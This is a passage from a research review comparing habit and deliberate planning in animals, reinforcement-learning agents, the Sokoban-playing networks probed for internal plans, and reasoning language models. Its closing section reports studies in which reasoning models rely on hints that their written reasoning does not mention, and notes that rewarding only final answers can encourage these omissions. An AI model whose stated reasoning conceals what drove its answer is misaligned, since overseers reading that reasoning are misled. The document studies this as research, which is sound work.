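The first term is small if the intention fits what the agent sees now and leads to the goal. The second term measures how far the goal-directed intention departs from habit. This is variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution by adjusting a simpler one. Habit is the prior, or starting assumption, and the goal-directed intention is the posterior, the revised estimate once the goal is known.

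The agent acts on an average of the two intentions, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). Suppose −1 means left and +1 means right. If the habitual intention is −1 with a variance of 0.25 and the goal-directed intention is +1 with a variance of 1, their weights are 4 and 1. The average is (4 × −1 + 1 × 1)/5 = −0.6, so the agent goes left. If the variances were swapped, it would go right. When the habit is precise enough, the agent also cuts short its search for a goal-directed intention, which saves computation.

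Han and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with cameras in a T-shaped maze, using 50 robots for each length of training. The robots first learned to take the left exit, which had the larger reward. The researchers then removed that reward and changed the robots' goal image to the right exit. In the next two trials, robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps took the right exit significantly more often than before, while those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps mostly kept going left. Some robots started towards the left exit and then turned round.

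This reproduces Adams's result with rats, but the test was easier in one respect. The researchers supplied the new goal, so the robot did not have to work out that the left exit was no longer worth reaching. When the reward moved after long training, the habit became less precise and the robot relied more on its goal-directed intention. It still adapted slowly, because training had tied that intention to the old habit and so made deliberation slow to change. Resistance to change after long practice may therefore come from something other than a strong habit.

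Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, start from a different question, which is why an agent should have two processes at all. Their answer is that it helps to describe one's own behaviour briefly, as a simple rule plus exceptions. Brief descriptions tend to capture what different tasks have in common, which makes new tasks easier to learn. Their agent has a default policy, π₀, for the simple rule and a control policy, π, that determines what it does. Training maximises

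expected reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, so this term keeps the default simple. L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the control policy given the default, and it grows as the two policies diverge. The constant λ sets how much reward a shorter description is worth.

At the junction, the default might be to turn left with a probability of 0.9. A full animal does better to turn right with a probability of 0.9, which raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 3.6, a gain of 3.2. Departing this far from the default takes about 2.5 bits of information, so with λ = 1 the departure is worth making. If the water were worth only 2, the gain would be 1.6, and the animal would do better to follow the default. The cost of control here comes from the complexity of the behaviour, whereas other theories attribute it to time or effort.

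Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to go to whichever of two goals a signal indicated. One goal was more common than the other, and the default policy learned to ignore the signal. The whole agent could reach both goals, but with the control policy removed it always went to the common one. In a simulation of contingency degradation, longer training made the agent slower to stop pressing a lever that no longer controlled the reward. Removing the default policy reduced this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. The model also reproduced people's slower responses when a word and its ink colour conflict, and their use of simple rules of thumb in decisions.

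With carefully chosen settings on the two-step task, the control policy behaved like a planner and the default policy like a model-free learner. Over a wider range of settings, both policies often mixed the two patterns, and either pattern could appear in either policy. This may fit the human data, which are also mixed, but it means that simplicity alone does not divide behaviour into model-based and model-free parts. The researchers also built in the two networks, so the results explain how two policies come to differ more than why there are two.

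The control policy had no built-in model of the task and learned from reward, as a model-free agent does. Its planner-like choices therefore do not prove that it predicted where they would lead. Akam and colleagues' agent produced the same pattern of choices with four stored rules. Moskovitz and colleagues' version of the task sometimes swapped the transitions and signalled the swap, but a network could have learned a second set of rules for the swapped transitions.

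## Planning in networks trained without a model

Stored rules can produce the same choices as planning, so researchers have to look inside a trained network to tell whether model-free training has created a planner. The best evidence so far comes from networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. An earlier, much smaller network that learned the two-step task shows why behaviour alone is not enough.

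### A recurrent network on the two-step task

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network, which can keep track of recent events because its activity at each step feeds into its activity at the next. At each step the network received the current screen, its last action and the last reward. Training adjusted the connection weights by a model-free method, which made an action more probable if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. The researchers gave the network no description of where each choice usually led.

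In the task Wang and colleagues used, choosing A led to the pink screen 80% of the time, and choosing B led to the blue screen 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and on each trial there was a 2.5% chance that these reward rates would swap. After training the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, they froze its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. Its choices had the model-based pattern. For example, when a choice led to its less likely screen and was rewarded, the network tended to switch to the other choice on the next trial. A planner's reward prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's, and a model-free learner's errors explained almost no additional variation.

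The network can learn with frozen weights because its activity also changes with experience. Suppose part of this activity represents the probability that blue is currently the better screen, starting at 0.5. The network chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A win there is nine times as likely if blue is the better screen, so the probability rises to 0.9. Allowing for a possible swap before the next trial, it becomes 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.88. If training has tied this activity to choosing B, the network switches to B with no change in its weights. Training slowly sets up the connections, which then let the network learn quickly within an episode through changes in its activity.

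*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang et al., 2016) reports an earlier version of the experiment that supports this explanation. When the network no longer received its last reward as an input, its performance fell to chance. In another experiment in the paper, networks had to find a goal in a maze, and the goal moved at the start of each episode. A recurrent network needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory did not improve between visits.

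But the network in the example never predicts where A or B will lead. It only estimates which screen is better and applies a stored response, like one of the agents that Akam and colleagues simulated. The 2016 paper suggests that its network worked this way. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, interpret the later result more strongly, citing it as a demonstration that "genuinely model-based computations" can arise in recurrent networks.

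Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested these explanations against each other. They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several kinds of model to the networks' choices. Models that plan and models that estimate which screen is better both fitted well overall, but only the second kind correctly predicted how the probability of each choice changed from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' activity came to resemble such an estimate more closely. The match that Wang and colleagues found between prediction errors is consistent with this, because the planner they used for comparison also estimated which screen was better. An agent that had learned the right value for each estimate would produce much the same errors.

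The two-step experiment therefore shows that a model-free training rule can produce a network that learns by a different rule, but it is weak evidence that the network plans. Wang and colleagues also propose that the brain works this way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly by itself. This would explain why Daw and colleagues found model-based prediction errors in the ventral striatum, since the prefrontal cortex would supply the predictions used to calculate those errors. The theory implies that disrupting dopamine signals during early training should prevent model-based control from developing.

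### An agent that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes obvious. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a recurrent network for such problems and relied on model-free training to produce a planning method, rather than building in a particular one.

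The most studied version has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates each square's numbers using those of the surrounding squares, and runs through all three layers three times before each move. Information can therefore spread across the board while the agent is deciding.

The trained agent behaves as if it plans. It rivals MuZero, which searches with a learned model, at Sokoban, and it handles levels with more boxes than it met in training. When Guez and colleagues gave it extra time to compute, by showing it the opening position ten times before it had to move, the share of levels it solved rose by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a replication of the training in which the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium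 ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time.

A network that doesn't plan could still benefit from extra time, because it might need several passes to spread information about the walls and boxes across the board before applying a learned rule of thumb.

### Reading future moves from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for planning inside an agent of this design. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. The definition does not require a separate model of the environment, as long as the agent predicts consequences somehow.

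Bush and colleagues used linear probes to find out whether the agent forms plans. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes was trained to predict whether the agent would step onto it later in the level and from which direction it would next arrive. Another set was trained to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way the next push would go. In both cases the possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

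For each answer, the probe multiplies each of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square by its own weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose there were only two numbers, 1 and 0, and the weights were (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "never". The totals would be 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for "left" and 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 for "never", so the probe would pick "left".

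Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained probes on the board itself, to check that the original probes were not simply computing the answers from the position. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better than those trained on the board. Adding the activity at neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square at that square.

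Over the whole board, the probes' predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow as the network computes, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several can grow at once. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those passes.

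That measure compares the predictions with what the agent later did, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. A comparison across training helps to rule this out. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when it had five extra steps to think. The copies whose future moves could be predicted more accurately also gained more from the extra steps.

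### Changing the plan

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In one type of level the agent had to walk one of the routes, and in the other it had to push a box along one. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200 per type.

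The intervention adds a probe's weights to the network's activity. In the example with two numbers, adding the weights for "never" changes the activity from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The total for "left" stays at 1, but the total for "never" rises from 0 to 4, so the probe's output changes from "left" to "never". Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" at squares on the short route and the weights for a direction at the square where the long route began. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

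| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better than random weights in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans. The evidence is clearest for the agent's own route and for the last layer. Random weights sometimes succeeded too, and their results varied widely between sets. With only two routes, a disturbance that makes the agent less likely to take the short one may be enough to send it along the other.

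The evidence is weakest for the evaluation condition. Bush and colleagues support it with examples in which the network forms an obvious but unworkable route and then replaces it with a longer one, or changes which box will go to which target. These examples show plans changing, but they do not show that the network predicted the consequences of the first plan and rejected it for that reason. Two routes might instead compete until the more active one suppresses the other.

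### How the network builds and prunes a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of this process in the connection weights of a similar agent. Its layers contain 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future movement. If a box stands on a square where a "right" channel is highly active, for example, the agent will push it right. Some channels hold plans for much later, so the network can store two pushes that will cross the same square at different times.

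The network starts a route by activating these channels next to boxes and targets. It then extends the route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. A kernel for moving right passes activity from each marked square to the square to its right. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets. The kernels that make a route turn are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

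Suppose a box has to travel six squares along a corridor, and each pass extends a route by one square. Building the route from the box alone would take six passes, but building from both ends at once would take three. Extra thinking time may help because long routes need more passes.

When a route meets an obstacle, the network puts negative numbers into the channels there. The kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. If two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

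This mechanism strengthens the case that the network evaluates routes, because it removes a route based on where it leads. It also shows that a network can learn part of a model through model-free training, since the kernels encode how each push changes a box's position. But ruling out impossible routes is a limited form of evaluation. A planner also compares the results of the possible routes, and a more active route does not necessarily lead to a better result.

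Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step and letting the network recalculate it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when they did it to the 59 movement channels, by 10.5% for the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% for 37 movement channels chosen at random. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, they tried to make the agent take a different action by changing the channels for box and agent movement, and succeeded 88.1% of the time.

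They also used the account to improve the agent. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty level after they made the route-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong. This suggests that the same local rule can build routes much longer than any the agent built in training. Parts of the network remain unexplained, including 21 channels they could not label.

### How far the Sokoban results generalise

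Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernel in four others that they trained separately, so the mechanism is not an accident of a single training run. It may, however, depend on the game. In Sokoban the agent sees the whole board, every move has a predictable result, and what happens to a box depends only on the squares around it. The network also stores its activity in a grid that matches the board, so one local rule can build routes anywhere on it. This method would not suit a game with hidden information or a problem that has no map.

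Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network of a different design that keeps no memory between moves. They cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues which found that a chess network looks ahead, although the study did not test for planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. They conclude that it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment. These networks plan in their internal activity, unlike a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

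### Devaluation tests for trained networks

The Sokoban agent had the same goal in training and in every test, so its plans do not show whether it would act differently if an outcome lost its value. Outcome devaluation is the obvious way to find out, but it needs some adapting for artificial networks.

A rat that has eaten its fill can feel that it is no longer hungry, but a network with frozen weights has only its current input and whatever its activity has carried over from earlier steps. Suppose a network has learned to turn left for food with a reward of 10, and the researchers then change that reward to 0 in the program that calculates rewards. At the junction, the network's input, memory and weights are the same as before, so it turns left with the same probability. This is true of any frozen policy, even one that searches a hundred steps ahead using values fixed in its weights. If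 the researchers let the weights change, the network may learn to turn right after enough trips without reward, but that would be ordinary relearning.

One solution is to give the network the current worth of each outcome as an input. It might receive the numbers 10 and 4 for food and water when the agent is hungry, and 0 and 4 when it is full. A network trained in both conditions could pass the test using stored responses, so researchers would have to test it with new numbers, such as 3 and 7. But the network could still follow the rule "turn left if the first number is larger", which works in this maze even if the network doesn't predict where either turn leads.

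The other solution is to let the network experience the food's new value away from the junction, as a rat does. This suits a recurrent network that receives its last reward as an input. With the weights frozen, the researchers would first let it visit the junction several times. They would then place it beside the food, without letting it choose a turn, and give it no reward. They would then return it to the junction and withhold all rewards. The network would turn right at once only if it connected the left turn with the food and the food with its new value.

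Passing this test would still not establish that the network planned, because it could pass by using the successor representation. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, makes the same point about animals in the classic experiments. A stricter test changes the routes instead of the rewards, and it requires a choice before the junction. The researchers could add the door and the nest, then start the network at the junction so that it can discover the new routes.

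| What changes, and how the network finds out | What a pass would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A reward, with no information about the change | Nothing, since only chance could produce a pass | Nothing about how the network chooses |
| A reward, through inputs it met in training | The choice depends on the input, perhaps through stored responses | The network does not use the input properly |
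| A reward, through new combinations of inputs | It has a general rule that relates worth to action, with or without a model | Its responses work only for familiar combinations |
| A reward, through experience away from the choice | It connects the action, the outcome and the outcome's new worth | It chooses from habit, or never learned to use such experience |
| The routes, through experience away from the first choice | It can combine steps that it learned separately, as a planner does | It relies on stored values or predictions, or never learned to use such experience |

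The last two kinds of failure are hard to interpret because a network learns to use only the kinds of information that helped it in training. A network that was never trained on changes of value outside its own choices may ignore them, even if it otherwise plans well. Researchers could include such changes in training and then test the network on an unfamiliar maze, because a pass in a familiar maze might come from a response learned for that particular change.

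Published devaluation tests on trained networks seem to be rare. The most direct is the maze experiment by Han and colleagues, in which robots that had trained for a long time mostly kept going to the old exit. The new goal image could affect only their goal-directed intention, which had less influence after long training. The goal-directed part still had the new goal, so the failure came from how the agent combined this intention with the habitual one. The experiment is weak evidence about what model-free training can achieve by itself, because the robots also learned to predict what they would see. Their weights also kept changing throughout, although two trials left little time for relearning.

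Wang and colleagues came close to a devaluation test with a network that had only model-free training. In a task first used with monkeys, only one of two targets gave a reward, and the two sometimes swapped values. After the network had encountered a swap at one target, its prediction error at the next appearance of the other target immediately reflected that target's new value. The weights were frozen, so the network must have inferred the change from its recent experience. But its training had included many such swaps, so it could have learned that the two targets always have opposite values. The test also measured the network's predictions, not its choices between the targets.

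Neither experiment tested whether a plan changes when the value of its outcome changes. Researchers could test this in Sokoban by training an agent on levels with more targets than boxes, where the colour of each target shows its current value. Partway through a level, they could change one target's colour to show that it is now worthless, hold the agent still, and use probes to see whether the planned route to that target disappears before the agent moves. To find out whether the new plan controls the agent's behaviour, they could restore the old route in the network's activity and see whether the agent pushes the box to the worthless target.

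## Reasoning before answering in language models

The Sokoban agent's plans exist only in its internal activity. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, so people can read at least some of what comes between the question and the answer. Its training can be model-free, like the Sokoban agent's.

### Rewarding only the final answer

A language model is a policy for choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first learns these probabilities by predicting text that people have written. Reinforcement learning can then adjust them so that rewarded answers become more likely.

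In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They did not first give it worked solutions to imitate, although the text it had already learned from presumably contained many. They instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separately marked parts. It was rewarded for a correct answer, which a program could check, and for keeping to the format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

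The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training rule compared them by a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 responses follow the format and four are correct. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct responses, including the reasoning tokens, and lowers it for every token in the incorrect ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The rule adjusts the policy directly, without using predictions of what any action leads to.

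During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more attempts at alternative methods, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common. Some of the growth in length occurred because Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, at which point both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is clearer evidence of what reward alone can do than the better-known DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on examples of readable reasoning and on human preferences.

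Reasoning of this kind is now standard. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and that the strongest open models reason by default. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. With such a setting, the user does part of the arbitration, but training can also teach the model to do it. *When2Think* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason and when to answer directly. During training, half of the responses start in each mode, so the model keeps getting experience of both.

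### Model-free training without habit

Model-free learning does not always produce habits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was model-free only in the sense that reward alone shaped the policy, and its answers are not fixed responses to its questions. When it answers, it can write down an intermediate result, use it in the next step, find a mistake and start again. The final answer can depend on thousands of tokens generated after the model received the question.

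Suppose a prompt describes the junction with food on the left, water on the right and an animal that has just eaten its fill. A reasoning model might write that left leads to food, that food is now worth nothing to the animal and that the animal should therefore turn right. This text covers both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria for deliberative control. Yet the model chose each token using probabilities shaped by past reward, without an explicit search. A series of trained responses can therefore resemble deliberation.

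Written reasoning is also not always planning. Much of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write is algebra, which, like long division, is not planning. Even a perfect written comparison of left and right would not be deliberation if the model would have answered "right" whatever it had written.

### The thought Markov decision process

Writing out reasoning takes time and earns no reward in itself, so it is not obvious why reinforcement learning would favour it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) give a general answer in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent, but lead it to act better afterwards.

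A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Hanna and Corrado's thought Markov decision process adds thought states and thought actions, which change the thought state but not the environment. At each step, the agent's policy uses the environment state s and the thought state τ to choose either a thought action or an environment action. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning it has written so far, a thought action adds a token to the reasoning, and an environment action adds a token to the answer.

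Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy takes no thought actions if rewards are never negative and the agent can always reach a positive reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think just to put off a penalty. Suppose an optimal policy takes k thought actions before it acts. Its value is then γᵏ times its value once it starts acting. An agent that took the same environment actions without the thoughts would get the same rewards k steps sooner, which would be worth more because γ is less than 1. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

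Learning can select thinking anyway, because a learner improves the policy it has and does not start with the best one. In each round of policy iteration, the method that Hanna and Corrado analyse, the agent works out the value of every available action on the assumption that it will follow its current policy afterwards, then switches to the best action. A thought that leads from τ to τ′ has the value γV(s,τ′). It replaces an environment action only if it beats all of them, including the one the agent would have taken, which requires

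γV(s,τ′) > V(s,τ)

The agent must therefore already behave better in one thought state than in another, by enough to make up for the delay that thinking causes. Thinking lets it use an existing ability that would otherwise go unused.

### Thinking in a row of ten positions

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions, a goal at the right-hand end and two thought states. In τ₀ the agent always moves left, away from the goal, and in τ₁ it always moves right. The discount factor is 0.9 for every step, including steps spent thinking.

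Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the agent is in τ₀, four moves away. Under its current policy it will never reach the goal, so the value of its state is 0. Moving one step right would not help, because the agent would then go back left. If it first switches to τ₁ and then makes the four moves, the reward comes on the fifth step, discounted to 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The first round of policy improvement therefore selects the thought that switches the agent to τ₁.

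Walking straight to the goal would be better still, at 0.9³ = 0.729, but the agent learns to do this from positions near the goal first, and only then from positions further back. This is because moving right without thinking saves a step only if the agent also moves on from the next position without thinking. Otherwise, it just thinks later. After four rounds, the agent walks directly when close to the goal but still thinks first when further away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

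Thinking can also help an agent that finds the goal by trial and error. Suppose it reaches the goal on 1% of attempts from τ₀ and 50% from τ₁, and switches to τ₁ by chance on 10% of attempts. It then reaches the goal by switching on 5% of all attempts, so it finds rewarded behaviour sooner than it would without thoughts.

In the row of positions, thinking disappears with practice, much as planning did in Labiosa and Hanna's agents once the fast policy had improved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead wrote longer responses as training went on. One likely reason is that a correct answer earned the same reward after ten thousand tokens as after a hundred. Another is that a network cannot store the best immediate answer to every possible question. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be especially useful to an agent with limited capacity, because thinking lets the agent apply what it already knows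 to new tasks.

Their theory explains why reward can favour thinking, but thinking in this sense need not involve prediction. They show this with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. It first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after the symbol A and to the upper left corner after B, and it could also produce these symbols itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for visiting first the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. An agent with the same early training but no access to the symbols learned much more slowly, and agents without the early training did not learn the task at all. The symbols worked as reminders of where to go, and the agent did not need to imagine either journey.

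Hanna and Corrado also checked whether language models meet the condition for learning to think. They gave 11 models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps. The steps improved every model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 5.1% to 96.1%, and Llama-2-7B from 0% to 48.8%. But the researchers supplied the steps, including the correct partial sums, so the models only had to do the last addition. The test shows that these models answer better after good reasoning, as the theory requires, but not that they would write such reasoning themselves. Hanna and Corrado did not train the models with reinforcement learning.

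### Switching between fast and slow reasoning

A trained reasoning model can work through a problem either briefly or at length. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that one model's shortest responses to mathematics problems usually began with "To" or "First" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When they forced two models to begin with "To", the smaller model kept 60% of its usual accuracy with responses 5.4 times shorter, and the larger kept 68% with responses 3.3 times shorter.

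To look for an internal counterpart, they collected pairs of short and long responses to the same problems and recorded the network's activity for each. They subtracted the activity for one response in each pair from that for the other and calculated the main direction, v, of these differences. They then changed the model's behaviour by replacing the activity h in a layer with h + αv at every token. A positive α makes the reasoning quicker, and a negative α makes it slower, with more checking and backtracking.

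In four models, this worked as a speed control. When the researchers sped the models up, accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than when they cut the usual reasoning off at a similar length. Slowing them down raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points above normal. Lin and colleagues also built an automatic version that speeds up in easy passages and slows down in hard ones. It measures difficulty by how much the network's predictions change between its early and late layers. On average, it improved accuracy by 1.3% and used 8.6% fewer tokens.

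Lin and colleagues compare the two modes to System 1 and System 2. In the fast mode, the model still works through a problem step by step but reconsiders less, so its fast reasoning is not habit. The direction seems to control how much the model writes and checks, and none of the experiments tested whether the model's answers depend on the current value of an outcome.

In *ALPHAONE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled a model's reasoning speed from outside the network. Their method inserts the word "wait" often early in the reasoning, then less and less often, and finally stops the model from using the word. With this schedule, QwQ-32B solved 53.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME instead of 40.0%, a difference of four problems, and its responses averaged 3,141 tokens instead of 4,058. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens. Without the schedule, their smallest model averaged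 7,280 tokens on these problems, so part of its improvement may come from finishing before the limit.

### Language models on the two-step task

Researchers can present the two-step task to a language model in words and add each choice and its result to the prompt. The weights stay frozen, so the model can learn only from the prompt. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on this and other psychological experiments. The commercial models that could do the task made choices at least as model-based as people's, and GPT-4's were significantly more model-based than people's. Models tended to be more model-based if they were larger or were prompted to take a step back before choosing.

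Akam and colleagues' agent switches after a rare win by using four stored rules, although *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) follows the usual interpretation of the task, that this switch requires an internal representation of where each choice leads. A language model may have another shortcut, because its training text may have included descriptions of the experiment and of how a planner would behave in it. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models predate the widespread use of reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do if they wrote out their reasoning first.

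### Predicting a choice and making one

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters, which they called Centaur, to predict people's choices. They used 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. When tested on people who were not in the training data, Centaur gave an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the same model before this training.

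A model can predict people's choices well without choosing as they do. Suppose people repeat their last choice nine times in ten and switch when an option stops giving rewards. A program that always assigns 90% probability to the last choice will predict them well. When a person switches, the program gets that choice wrong, then predicts that the person will stay with the new option. But if the program makes its own choices, it will switch at random one time in ten, regardless of the rewards it gets.

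Centaur seems to have a similar problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task in which one option won 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped on trial 50. Centaur predicted people's choices well when it could see their earlier ones, but when it generated a whole series of choices itself, its behaviour did not match theirs. In another task, people explored less as they ran out of trials, but Centaur's generated choices did not show this change. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought.

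Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that small models of human behaviour do more than copy a person's past choices. They trained 14 models on the same data, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on new participants. They then removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models lost 16% of what they had learned. When the details of what people saw and won were also replaced with phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. This suggests that the odd wording skewed the predictions as well as removing information, so the test may exaggerate how much the models normally use those details. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models do not explain how people choose, but can show how much of people's behaviour is predictable and so how much a theory still has to explain.

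Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used a language model in this way on the two-step task. They found people whose choices it predicted better than the standard mixture of model-based and model-free values did, and looked at which groups of internal features went with the better predictions. Using these findings, AI agents wrote an extended theory that allows for missed responses, changing weights and sudden switches of strategy. Sun and colleagues measured fit by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better model. In new data from 206 people, it was 268.8 for the standard mixture, 262.5 for the extended theory and 268.7 for a theory developed from behaviour alone. In a second group of 100 people, the figures were 478.3, 466.0 and 473.5. The improvement is modest, but like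 Lei and Solway's results it suggests that fixed weights miss part of what people do. The result concerns people's strategies and does not show that the language model uses any of them.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning shows where its answer came from by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time.

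Whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, and its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An unmentioned hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but not whether the steps the model did write affected its answer or only rationalised it afterwards.

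Rewarding only final answers can encourage such omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which 75% of the hints given in training were correct, so a model could get about three quarters of the reward by copying them, whatever it wrote as its reasoning. The paper compares ordinary reinforcement learning with methods that make the prompt influence the answer through the written reasoning. Models trained with these methods mentioned the hint more often, and their answers depended more on the reasoning and less directly on the prompt.

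A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by the small open model Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

| Type of problem | Accuracy without changes | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
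| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The arithmetic problems had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements, but this difference does not explain the pattern. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task, while misleading statements did so only 6.5% of the time in the school problems. The model seems to rely more on its written steps when it finds a problem difficult.

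The low figure for easy problems could mean that the model ignored its written steps, or that it detected the error in them and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share of recoveries it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was less likely to carry errors through to its answer at every level of difficulty. That could mean that its written reasoning affects its answers less, or that it checks its reasoning better.

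Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided some of this ambiguity by predicting which wrong answer each change should produce. Their problems were chains of two to six made-up facts, where each step names an item that the next step has to look up. They replaced one item with another that also appeared in the facts, so a model that used the step should reach a specific wrong answer. When they edited the text, Qwen3-4B gave that answer 88.2% of the time.

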